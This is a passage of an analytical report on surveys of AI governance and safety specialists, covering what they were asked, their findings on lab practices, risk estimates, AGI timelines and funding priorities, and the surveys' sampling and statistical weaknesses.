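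AE Studio's current site drops the word "top" and makes the claim about alignment researchers in general, in the present tense. This corrects the description of the sample but doesn't mention the survey, its size or its date, so a reader in late 2026 could easily mistake an answer from early 2024 for current opinion. It would be more accurate to say that in early 2024, fewer than one in ten of about 125 self-selected respondents agreed that alignment research was on track.

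## What have surveys of AI governance specialists asked, and what did they find?

AE Studio surveyed only technical alignment researchers, so the main evidence on the views of people in AI governance comes from two other surveys, one by Rethink Priorities in October and November 2022 and one by GovAI in spring 2023. Both focused on what people should do about the risks of AI.

### Theories of victory and intermediate goals

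Rethink Priorities ran the first survey, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Rethink Priorities believed that longtermist AI governance lacked "strategic clarity", meaning that people wanted to reduce the risk from AI but did not know which aims were worth pursuing. It invited 229 people to take the survey, and 107 responded.

Respondents described their "theory of victory", the main plan they would propose for managing transformative AI so that the results are good and lasting. (Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) They also said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but less specific than a particular project. The questionnaire gave examples from global health, such as developing cheaper malaria vaccines.

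Suppose one respondent's theory of victory is a treaty under which the leading countries stop training more powerful models until researchers know how to make them safe. The treaty would need a way to detect violations, so an intermediate goal might be for governments to know who owns large numbers of AI chips. Paying a lawyer to draft a bill on chip sales would be a project serving this goal. Another respondent's theory of victory is that one careful company stays ahead of its rivals. That respondent might see little use in tracking chips and prefer to protect the company's models from theft. The two could rate the goals differently even if they agreed about every fact.

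AI governance specialists might also disagree about what counts as victory. The research group Convergence Analysis argues in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* that the aim should be a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible. One reader replied that some people would accept human extinction if AIs were worthy successors, though he did not share this view.

The survey also asked respondents to suggest other intermediate goals and to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and the arrival date of transformative AI. The funding questions are open to bias because many people who know the field well also work in it, and anyone whose project served one of the 53 goals had a reason to favor funding that goal.

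The March 2023 announcement contains no results. Readers at first had to request access to a folder with a summary, and one organiser said he approved every request, usually within a day. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the organiser had changed his mind about the risks and benefits and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users. Readers must still follow the organisers' policy on sharing information from the report, so its figures are harder to discuss in public than Clarke's or Bensinger's.

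The answers also became outdated quickly. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, just as the survey ended. The organiser wrote in a LessWrong comment that Rethink Priorities had asked its questions before this and other events changed the work available in AI governance, and that later readers might notice "odd omissions". He still considered the report a good overview for people who knew the basics, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. He mentioned a possible follow-up in a year or two, but Rethink Priorities does not seem to have published one.

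### Fifty practices for AI companies

The GovAI survey is much better documented. Schuett and colleagues describe the 92 experts they invited as a purposive sample, meaning they chose people for their knowledge rather than at random. They judged expertise by publications and roles at relevant organisations, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of the 92 responded.

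Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as companies with similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Schuett and colleagues took the statements from the companies' existing practices and plans, from the literature and from conversations with experts. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional.

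On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices each had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents. The table shows three of these practices, another on pausing development, and the seven with the lowest average ratings.

| AGI labs should... | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or didn't know | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.90 |
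| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.88 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% | 4% | 1.61 |
| Adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 57% | 6% | 37% | 1.00 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 78% | 8% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 73% | 10% | 18% | 0.90 |
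| Notify people whom a model will harm | 56% | 6% | 39% | 0.89 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models | 59% | 15% | 26% | 0.72 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 57% | 16% | 27% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 13% | 45% | 0.44 |

Only the last practice lacked majority support, though more people agreed with it (16) than disagreed (five). Most of the others were neutral or did not know. The risk management framework also did badly, mainly because a quarter of respondents chose "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues think they should have explained the concept better.

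### Did the field agree, or only the people on the list?

Non-response can't explain the strongest results. Even if all 41 people who didn't respond opposed pre-deployment risk assessments, the 50 supporters would still be a majority (54%) of the 92 people invited. Under the same very unlikely assumption, a practice with average support would be backed by about 47% of those invited.

The invitation list is the bigger problem. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team" and that they probably missed some leading experts. They recommend that later surveys include younger and less well-known people, and specialists in fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. They worry less about the small sample, because they believe their 92 names covered a large share of the leading experts in a small field. This is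 plausible if "leading" means well known in the circles around GovAI, but someone who thinks AGI is a distraction from present harms would be less likely to build the track record needed for an invitation.

The affiliations of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named give some idea of how closely connected these groups were. Eleven gave Google DeepMind, two gave Open Philanthropy and one gave GovAI itself. Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about the 2020 survey, noting that its respondents had chosen careers in reducing a danger they already believed in.

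The wording also made agreement easy. Respondents could support "appropriate safety restrictions" or "adequate measures" against espionage without agreeing on what was appropriate or adequate. Similarly, the 92% who wanted companies to pause when they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" could have had very different thresholds in mind, and some may have expected no model to reach theirs for decades. Respondents also never had to choose between two practices that compete for the same money.

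Support was weaker for more specific statements. The general statement about safety restrictions had a mean rating of 1.80, while the statement that companies should strongly consider offering powerful models only through an online interface, which lets them control access, had a mean of 1.19. Schuett and colleagues agree that abstract wording probably raised the ratings. They call this "a feature, not a bug" because it identifies broadly supported principles and leaves others to work out the details. That is a reasonable plan for further work, but agreement on principles is weak evidence that the same people would support a particular regulation.

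Respondents also suggested 50 further practices, including protection for whistleblowers and limits on model size. Only two suggestions came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which a company would join forces with a rival instead of racing it. People rarely give the same answers to an open-ended question, and the most obvious ideas were already on the list. Still, the survey would have shown much less agreement if respondents had written the list themselves instead of rating the organisers' ideas.

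*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the views of a broader group of 76 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They assessed 27 measures and considered many of them effective and technically feasible. The measures with the most support had agreement above 60% in all four risk areas. This suggests that support for outside scrutiny and early testing extends beyond GovAI's contacts. It doesn't show whether the near-unanimity among those contacts would hold in a broader group, because asking whether a measure would reduce a particular risk is a harder test than asking whether companies should adopt it.

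### Did company staff agree more than outsiders?

In *New Survey*, GovAI's summary of the survey, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues write that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree most with the practices. They report mean agreement of 1.54 among people at AGI labs, 1.36 in civil society (think tanks and non-profit organisations) and 1.16 in academia, and describe the difference between the labs and each of the other groups as statistically significant.

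The appendix to the full paper does not support this. It gives each group's mean for every practice, and averaging these 50 means produces very different figures.

| | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean reported in the text | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Average of the 50 means in the appendix | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
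| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The appendix seems to cover slightly fewer academics and people from civil society than the 13 of each in the main text. But both include 25 people at AGI labs, so the two figures for that group should be nearly the same.

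The significance test also has problems. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which counts pairs of answers, one from each group, and they report a count of 1,106,715 for AGI labs and civil society. Even if 25 people in one group and 13 in the other had each rated all 50 statements, there would be only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, so the reported count is too high. With correct figures, the test would still overstate the certainty of the result, because it treats all the ratings as independent. Each person gave about 45 ratings, and these are related because some people rate more generously than others.

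The three groups seem to have been about equally favourable overall. Staff at AGI labs were less keen on pausing and on involving governments, and keener on letting other companies' researchers examine their models, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The pattern might reflect a preference for oversight by peers over oversight by a regulator. It could also reflect the views of one company, since at least 11 of the 25 lab staff probably worked at Google DeepMind.

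Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women. Women gave the higher average rating for 38 of the 50 practices and men for 11, with one tie. The same 14 women produced all 38 of those results, so a few enthusiastic people among them would be enough to cause this pattern.

### What technical researchers wanted funders to pay for

Two years later, O'Brien and colleagues covered a related topic in the IAPS survey. They left out governance and sociotechnical research so that they could cover technical work in detail. Their results still matter for policy because they are addressed to governments as well as private funders.

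Respondents considered some security work very important but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much. For example, controlling access to AI models averaged 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, with four ratings on each. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cybersecurity or the security of hardware and infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas need larger and longer programmes, which governments are best placed to fund. The low tractability scores are consistent with that, but they could also mean that respondents doubted more money would help.

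Research on the theory of machine learning came last, much as theory had in AE Studio's survey. Raters disagreed most about AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. The combined variance of those ratings was 2.8; it would have been about 4 if half of the raters had chosen 1 and the other half 5. The variance for monitoring AI agents was below 0.5.

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved tests for dangerous capabilities, which O'Brien and colleagues note matches GovAI's result. The agreement is some evidence for the finding, since the two surveys recruited differently and asked different questions. But the IAPS team had modelled its survey partly on GovAI's, and several of the top scores are based on only a few specialists' ratings.

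The organisers received fewer responses than they had originally aimed for, and they suggest paying respondents next time. They also could not rule out that some invited experts had forwarded the questionnaire to others. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105.

### Larger and more varied panels

Several recent consultations have reached people GovAI's survey missed. The largest, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a Delphi study of 272 experts from different countries. Organisers of a Delphi study usually question a panel in several rounds and show members the group's answers so they can reconsider their own. The panel considered weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power and false information among the most important risks. The experts placed most of the responsibility on the developers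 of the most advanced AI and those who govern it. They judged that several risks would still have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic countermeasures.

Agreement means something different in a Delphi study than in an ordinary survey, because participants see the group's answers and may move towards them, either because they have learned something or because they don't want to stand out. The method can also bring out disagreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used it partly for this purpose, questioning European policymakers, researchers and non-governmental organisations in two rounds to find the main tensions in the future of AI governance.

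*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 AI policy experts about a tool for comparing policies. Six worked in government or had recently done so, eleven were in academia or think tanks, four were in the corporate sector and three were entrepreneurs. In GovAI's survey, by contrast, nobody selected "government" as their sector. The interviews were meant to improve the tool and can't show how common any opinion is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) can't show this either, because it summarises points of agreement among AI researchers instead of polling them.

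### Do governance specialists have a different background?

GovAI's respondents included 32 men, 14 women and five people who preferred not to say. Women made up 30% of those who gave their gender, compared with about 10% in AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers. A gap this large would be very unlikely if both groups had been random samples from populations with the same share of women.

But neither GovAI nor AE Studio surveyed a random sample. GovAI's named respondents also include technical researchers, such as Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Schuett and colleagues did not publish gender by sector, and a sector breakdown would not separate governance from technical staff, because AGI labs employ both. GovAI's organisers chose whom to invite and may have tried to include more women, while AE Studio surveyed whoever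 answered a forum post. The gender balance of the 92 people GovAI invited is not public, so we can't tell whether women were more willing than men to respond.

The result does fit the data from MATS, where female applicants leaned more towards governance than male applicants did. Together, the two findings make it plausible that men make up a smaller share of people in governance than in technical alignment, but they don't show how much smaller. A fair comparison would need one survey that recruited both groups in the same way and recorded each respondent's gender and type of work.

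There is even less evidence about other characteristics. GovAI asked only about gender and sector, and Rethink Priorities' announcement includes no personal details. The IAPS survey included questions about experience, but only 43 of its 53 respondents answered the background questions. Of those, 36 named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise and three named public policy or governance. The survey by Bo and colleagues, which had 25 governance respondents, is the best place to look for differences in education or region of work. None of these surveys can show whether governance specialists are older than technical researchers or come from different countries.

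## What do invited leaders say the field needs?

The IAPS survey asked specialists which technical research should be funded. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences for the effective altruism movement, has twice asked more broadly where the whole field should put more people, money or attention. CEA staff sent the first survey to 54 AI safety experts in 2023, and the second to guests at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Ollie Rodriguez, who was called Ollie Base until August 2025, worked on both surveys and ran the second.

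### Whom the 2023 survey reached

Justen, Base and Li conducted the first survey for the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum. They wrote to 54 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and GovAI, and 19 replied. Eleven respondents worked on governance or strategy and eleven on technical questions, including three who did both. This work could be grantmaking or field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people) as well as research, so some respondents may have done no research themselves.

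All the respondents were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Justen and colleagues warn that the results reflect the views of "AI safety experts who are well-known to experienced CEA employees" rather than those of everyone in AI safety, and that respondents filled in the questionnaire quickly.

### The people they wanted to recruit

Respondents rated whether they wanted more or less AI safety outreach to various groups. Information security experts, who can protect AI models from theft, came first.

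| Respondents | Groups they most wanted to reach, in order |
|---|---|
| All | Information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning |
| Governance | Information security experts; current policymakers; promising PhD students in machine learning and graduate policy students (tied) |
| Technical | Information security experts and promising PhD students in machine learning (tied); current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science (tied) |

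Academics ranked above policymakers in the combined results, even though governance respondents ranked policymakers higher and technical respondents ranked the two equally. The three people who did both governance and technical work, or a few blank answers, could explain this discrepancy. The order below first place therefore depended on very few people.

Respondents were also told to consider how hard each group would be to reach. Someone who thought the field badly needed senior officials, but expected them to ignore any approach, could reasonably have given them a low rating. The ratings therefore show which groups respondents thought were worth trying to recruit, which may differ from the groups they thought the field needed most.

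In their written answers, many respondents asked for more seniority and more expertise that is "legible", or recognisable to outsiders, such as senior machine learning researchers and policymakers with technical knowledge. For technical work, they also wanted people who could get projects done, and for governance work, people with good networks, communication skills or technical credentials. One complaint was that few people had both an impressive technical record and a strong understanding of the risks.

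Respondents named many other problems, including unhelpful research, slow progress on evaluations, the popularity of open-source models, the slow pace of the US Congress and too much funding. Nobody rated anyone else's suggestions, so any of these could be one person's opinion. Justen and colleagues compare this part of the survey to a brainstorm and expect respondents would disagree about many of the ideas.

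Governance respondents were slightly keener than technical ones to recruit top female students and professionals in the United Kingdom and the United States. This is one of the few places where either CEA survey addresses demographics. The groups were very small, though, and Justen and colleagues doubt that such differences mean much.

### Should AI safety keep its distance from effective altruism?

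A majority agreed that most organisations with an effective altruism brand should drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety. A majority also wanted separate student groups for effective altruism and AI safety at the top 20 universities. They were less sure about the top 100, perhaps because smaller universities may not have enough interested students for two groups.

Respondents seemed to think that engaging with the movement improved people's safety work a little, but that the movement had a mixed reputation among outsiders. Fourteen rated whether engaging with it makes equally talented people's safety work better or worse, and the mean was 4.9. Thirteen rated how people outside the movement who do important safety work view it, and the mean was 4.0. Justen and colleagues describe the second set of answers as evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral ones,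 so 4 was presumably the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which would make 4.9 slightly positive.

Respondents who saw a benefit mentioned sound reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. Respondents also criticised the movement for an association with cults and said it could steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. Justen and colleagues advise readers to take the favourable rating "with a grain of salt", because CEA is less likely to know experts who think the movement makes safety work worse. Five of the 19 respondents gave no rating.

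Governance respondents most strongly supported the statement that AI safety should include many more people who are "not into EA", and agreed with it much more than technical respondents did. This is plausible because people who need to persuade officials have more to lose from an unpopular association than people who study neural networks. Both groups still strongly agreed that most EA outreach should include AI safety.

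Respondents disagreed about how much of the movement's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years. They were asked to assume that the current share was 30%, and direct answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One person suggested 25% because they didn't find the current uses of extra resources very exciting, but wondered whether better uses might justify more than 30%.

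They also disagreed about how quickly to spend. About eight people preferred a steady pace because they expected good opportunities to continue for five to ten years. Four or five (the published counts differ) thought the next one or two years were especially important for the field, and about five thought the next few months were especially important for policy. Those who wanted to spend faster mentioned short timelines, the upcoming AI summit in the United Kingdom and the US election. Others replied that the field was immature and that governments would offer more chances later.

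### The 2026 Summit survey

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers the 59 Summit guests who let the organisers share their answers. It doesn't report how many people attended or answered, so outsiders can't tell how many withheld their answers. The organisers acknowledge that respondents were selected twice, first by invitation and then by their willingness to share.

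In 2023, CEA's staff noted that they, not a language model, wrote the summaries. According to a note at the top of the 2026 report, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the writing, and the staff checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

Survey respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The middle half of respondents gave between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

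The question does not mention AI, so the 25% is not an estimate of AI risk alone. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and put most of the probability on the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% lies between the medians from 2020 and 2021 (10% and 30%), but those questions were about AI and had no time limit.

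Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, as Bensinger's respondents had with "drastically less". One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans as we know them were gone but humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought this might not make the future bad. If both expected people to gradually hand power to AIs that share human values, the first would leave that future out of their estimate and the second might include it.

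### When they expected AGI

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or several together, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as fully automatable if people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer had bought those machines.

| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 48 | 59 |
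| Median year | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

Thirteen respondents (22%) saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 43 (73%) by 2035. The definition of AGI covers the work of cooks, barbers and builders, so it requires robots as well as software. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone, and several others made similar comments.

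A commenter on the report argued that the survey understated how uncertain AGI timelines are. He cited forecasts of superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than AGI, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. A reader called Buck pointed out that each of these ranges describes one person's uncertainty, while the survey's range shows how much respondents' middle estimates differ. If all 59 respondents had answered 2033, the survey would show no spread, even if each of them thought AGI might take another century.

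The table shows little about how uncertain individual respondents were. The typical respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The organisers didn't ask for a date beyond the 50% point, so we can't tell whether respondents placed most of the remaining probability in the 2030s or spread it over centuries.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25. If the two estimates were unrelated, a sample of 59 would still show a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time.

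### More work on human takeover, less on misaligned AI?

Respondents also rated whether the community working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Support was clearest for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it, and the mean was 0.78. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future go well and not just prevent disaster, had a mean of 0.51.

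Respondents slightly favoured fewer resources for work on misaligned AI takeover (mean −0.14), the danger that much of the field developed around. The organisers found this perhaps the most surprising result. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

Jan, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, was not surprised, because he thought respondents had read the question in two ways. Two people could both consider every problem on the list underfunded, and human takeover the most neglected, yet give different answers. One who imagines that the community's total resources could grow would answer "more" for everything. The other, assuming a fixed budget, would answer "less" for misaligned AI, because it already receives the most and the extra money for human takeover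 has to come from somewhere.

This is a serious problem for the mean of −0.14. The 59 ratings add up to about −8, so if eight people who answered "less" had chosen the middle option, the mean would have been roughly zero. The ranking is more reliable, because someone who imagines a growing budget will tend to rate every problem higher, which affects the gap between two problems less than it affects either rating. Human takeover was rated almost a full point higher than misaligned AI, and Jan's explanation can't easily account for all of that gap.

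In a separate question, respondents could pick, from 14 sub-fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were in the top group. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%, which is less than the 21% or so that each option would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

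Political work may have received more votes because the list included several kinds of it. A respondent who favoured it could spend all three votes on it, whereas a supporter of technical research could give "technical AI safety research" only one. The low result for technical research also doesn't mean that respondents considered it unimportant, because the question was about extra resources and some may have thought it already had plenty.

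The 15% figure looks slightly wrong. The organisers report 58 respondents to this question, but eight out of 58 rounds to 14% and nine rounds to 16%. Nine out of 59 is 15%, so someone (or the AI model) probably divided by the wrong total. The mistake doesn't affect any conclusion, but the check for errors missed it.

### Did attendees agree that talent is the main constraint?

According to the report's summary, attendees "broadly agree that talent is the binding constraint on AI safety". This claim comes from memos that attendees wrote and shared at the Summit, not from the survey. The published survey questions did not cover whether talent or money was scarcer.

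Memos come only from people with a point to make and the time to write it, while a survey also counts respondents who disagree or don't care. If ten guests write that the field needs better people and nobody writes a reply, the others may agree, or they may not have been interested enough to argue. The organisers don't say how many memos contain this claim or how many people wrote them.

The other points of "broad consensus", which come from the same source, include the views that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight and that aligned AI could be as dangerous as misaligned AI if it helps a small group entrench its power. The survey's result on human takeover provides some separate support for the second view. The memos also showed disagreement about how well alignment is going and whether having AI do alignment research is a real plan or merely a hope.

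The claim about talent may still be right. The researcher Richard Ngo, one of the report's critics, argued elsewhere on the Effective Altruism Forum that shortages of talent are a far bigger obstacle than shortages of money. He thinks money often can't help persuade the right people, and that several of the most influential AI researchers accept that the risk exists but still don't think clearly about it. Where money is short, he mainly blames political and ideological limits on the largest funder and a lack of trusted networks to distribute the rest of the money. So a project might fail to get a grant even though the field has plenty of money.

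"Talent" is also a vague answer. One reader of the Summit report asked which talents a person needs to start and lead a competent organisation, and whether those were the only talents the field lacked.

### Objections to the Summit survey

Jan's main complaint was that CEA had selected heavily for guests with the outlook common in effective altruism and at two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this group accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Rodriguez accepted the description as fair for an event focused on existential risk.

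Ngo replied that this missed the point, because other groups care about existential risk too. He listed people around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loosely defined group, including himself and Jan, that studies social and political dangers and interactions among many AIs. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo suggested the stricter test of whether CEA had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI. He didn't know the guest list but expected a middling score.

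Ngo's own objection was that only a few people in each group were real thought leaders, and that an average over everyone at such a large gathering mixed them with people of much lower standing. He therefore thought "AI safety leaders" was the wrong name for the sample. The announcement *Summit on Existential Security 2023* gives him some support, because the organisers expected that earlier edition to be especially valuable for less well-connected people. But somebody would have to decide who the thought leaders are before polling only them, and Ngo's list would probably differ from CEA's.

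Jan also described an "echo chamber" in which organisers invite like-minded people, have them read memos by the group's central figures, poll them and announce that leaders agree. The organisers' reading list had included several widely read memos in favour of more attention to AI-enabled human takeover.

Rodriguez confirmed that some talks and popular memos had stressed this risk, and that some people had read the memos before answering. He doubted that this had strongly influenced the answers. The organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes soon after opening the memo platform, and some memos they had initially recommended received fewer votes than others. He also thought many guests had considered these questions long before, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he did not have complete data.

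The votes are weak evidence, because people also vote for memos that have just persuaded them. Still, to create the majority, the memos would have needed a large effect, changing the answers of at least 14 of the 43 supporters. The organisers could check for this effect by comparing early answers with late ones, if the form recorded submission times.

Rodriguez defended the report's presentation by saying that his main impression from the survey was that views varied widely. The risk estimates did vary widely, from 5% to 95%. He did not reply to Jan's point about the two ways of reading the question on resources.

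The blogger titotal argued more generally that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Even if every guest had responded, the survey would therefore have missed much of the disagreement about AI. The organisers acknowledged a similar bias in their risk figures.

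### Does the field have too few senior people?

Respondents to both surveys asked for more experienced colleagues. In 2023, many asked directly for senior people. There is less evidence in 2026, and the clearest statement comes from one respondent, who thought recruiting experienced people able to found and lead organisations was much more important than recruiting juniors. The same respondent thought most AI safety fellowships served as internship programmes for the big AI companies.

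These requests fit AE Studio's finding that most of its alignment respondents were under 30 and had been involved for less than two years. They also fit *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, which draws on more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, around a similar summit in February 2024. One theme was a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, partly from newcomers who arrived after the subject became prominent. A field that grows this way will have many junior people for each person able to supervise them.

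But leaders' wish for more senior people doesn't show how many the field already has. If the work required 60% of staff to be senior, leaders could want more whether the current share was 10% or 40%. Similarly, governance respondents' call for more people from outside effective altruism suggests that they thought the movement was overrepresented in AI safety, but none of them estimated its share.

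The only personal detail either survey published is the 2023 respondents' type of work, which covers just 19 people whom CEA already knew. The respondents' positions may also affect which shortages they notice. For example, a director who receives 500 applications for a junior post but spends a year looking for a head of research will report a lack of senior talent, while the rejected applicants might say the field lacks jobs.

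## How much can samples this small say about the whole field?

A survey of part of a field can be wrong about the whole in two ways. *Chance error* comes from which people happen to be sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Selection error* occurs when the people who answer differ systematically from the rest of the field, and asking more people in the same way does not reduce it. In the direct surveys, chance error is moderate for questions that all respondents answered and very large for small subgroups. Selection error, which nobody has measured, could be larger still.

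### Chance error

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people has some characteristic, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If researchers drew many random samples, about 95% of them would give a share within this margin of the field's true share.

About 90% of the men and women in AE Studio's survey were men. For 125 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 125) ≈ 0.053, or about five percentage points either way, which would be precise enough to show that men greatly outnumber women. If half of the 12 or so women agreed with some statement, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.283, or about 28 points, so the true share of women who agree could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Halving a margin of error requires four times as many respondents.

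The formula assumes that the field is much larger than the sample, so it slightly overstates the margin of error when the sample is a large share of the field. If there were only 500 alignment researchers, a sample of 125 would be a quarter of them, and the first margin would fall from 5.3 points to 4.6.

Both calculations assume random sampling, which none of the direct surveys used. Suppose a field has 800 men and 200 women, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women answer a questionnaire. The sample has 160 men and 20 women, so it is 89% male. The margin of error is under five points, so the range misses the true figure of 80%. If reminders double both response rates, the margin of error shrinks, but the sample is still 89% male.

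### Worst-case bounds

An organiser who knows how many people she invited can work out how far non-response could have skewed a result. If the response rate is *r* and the share of respondents who gave some answer is *p*, the true share among everyone invited lies between *rp*, if none of the non-respondents would have given that answer, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them would have.

In the 2020 survey, 75 of 135 people answered, and 69% of them (about 52 people) had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. If none of the 60 non-respondents had lowered theirs, the share among all 135 would be 38%, and if all of them had, it would be 83%. So the survey can't strictly prove that most of the people invited had lowered their estimates.

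Such extremes are unlikely. The error equals the share of non-respondents multiplied by the gap between respondents and non-respondents. If 50% of the non-respondents had lowered their estimates, the true figure would be about 61%, eight points below the published one.

The distance between the bounds is 1 − *r*, whatever the sample size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research group AI Impacts received 2,778 answers from 18,459 working email addresses in its October 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. This sample is far larger than any in the direct surveys, but its worst-case bounds are almost twice as wide as those for the 2020 survey.

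| Survey | Answered | Response rate | Margin of error for a 50% answer | Distance between worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 | 56% | ±11 points | 44 points |
| GovAI, 2023 | 51 | 55% | ±14 | 45 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | 107 | 47% | ±9 | 53 |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | 38% | ±15 | 62 |
| Meta Coordination Forum, 2023 | 19 | 35% | ±22 | 65 |
| IAPS, 2024–25 | 53 | 10% | ±13 | 90 |
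| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 | Unknown | ±9 | Cannot be calculated |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | ±2 | 85 |

AE Studio's survey was an open call, so it has no response rate from which to calculate bounds. Where bounds can be calculated, they cover only the people on the invitation list. Critics of the Summit survey objected to the guest list, so even a 100% response rate would not have resolved their objection.

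### How much of the field answered?

By one count of staff at known safety organisations, the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025 (two half-time workers count as one). Technical work accounted for about 300 of these in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Everything else, such as governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to about 500.

Dividing a survey's respondents by these totals would not give a reliable share of the field, because the surveys count people and the totals count full-time equivalents. By that calculation, AE Studio's 125 respondents would be between a fifth and two fifths of the technical researchers, depending on whether one uses the 2025 or the 2022 figure. But a student who spends one evening a week on alignment counts as one respondent and only a small fraction of a full-time equivalent, and if she works alone she is not in the totals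 at all. About 20% of AE Studio's sample had no funding for their work.

The count is also uncertain. Its compiler found organisations with an AI search tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. One academic replied that the count covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses many university researchers who do the same work, and suggested searching Chinese research institutes. Other errors inflate the count. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them were relevant. The training and research organisation Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

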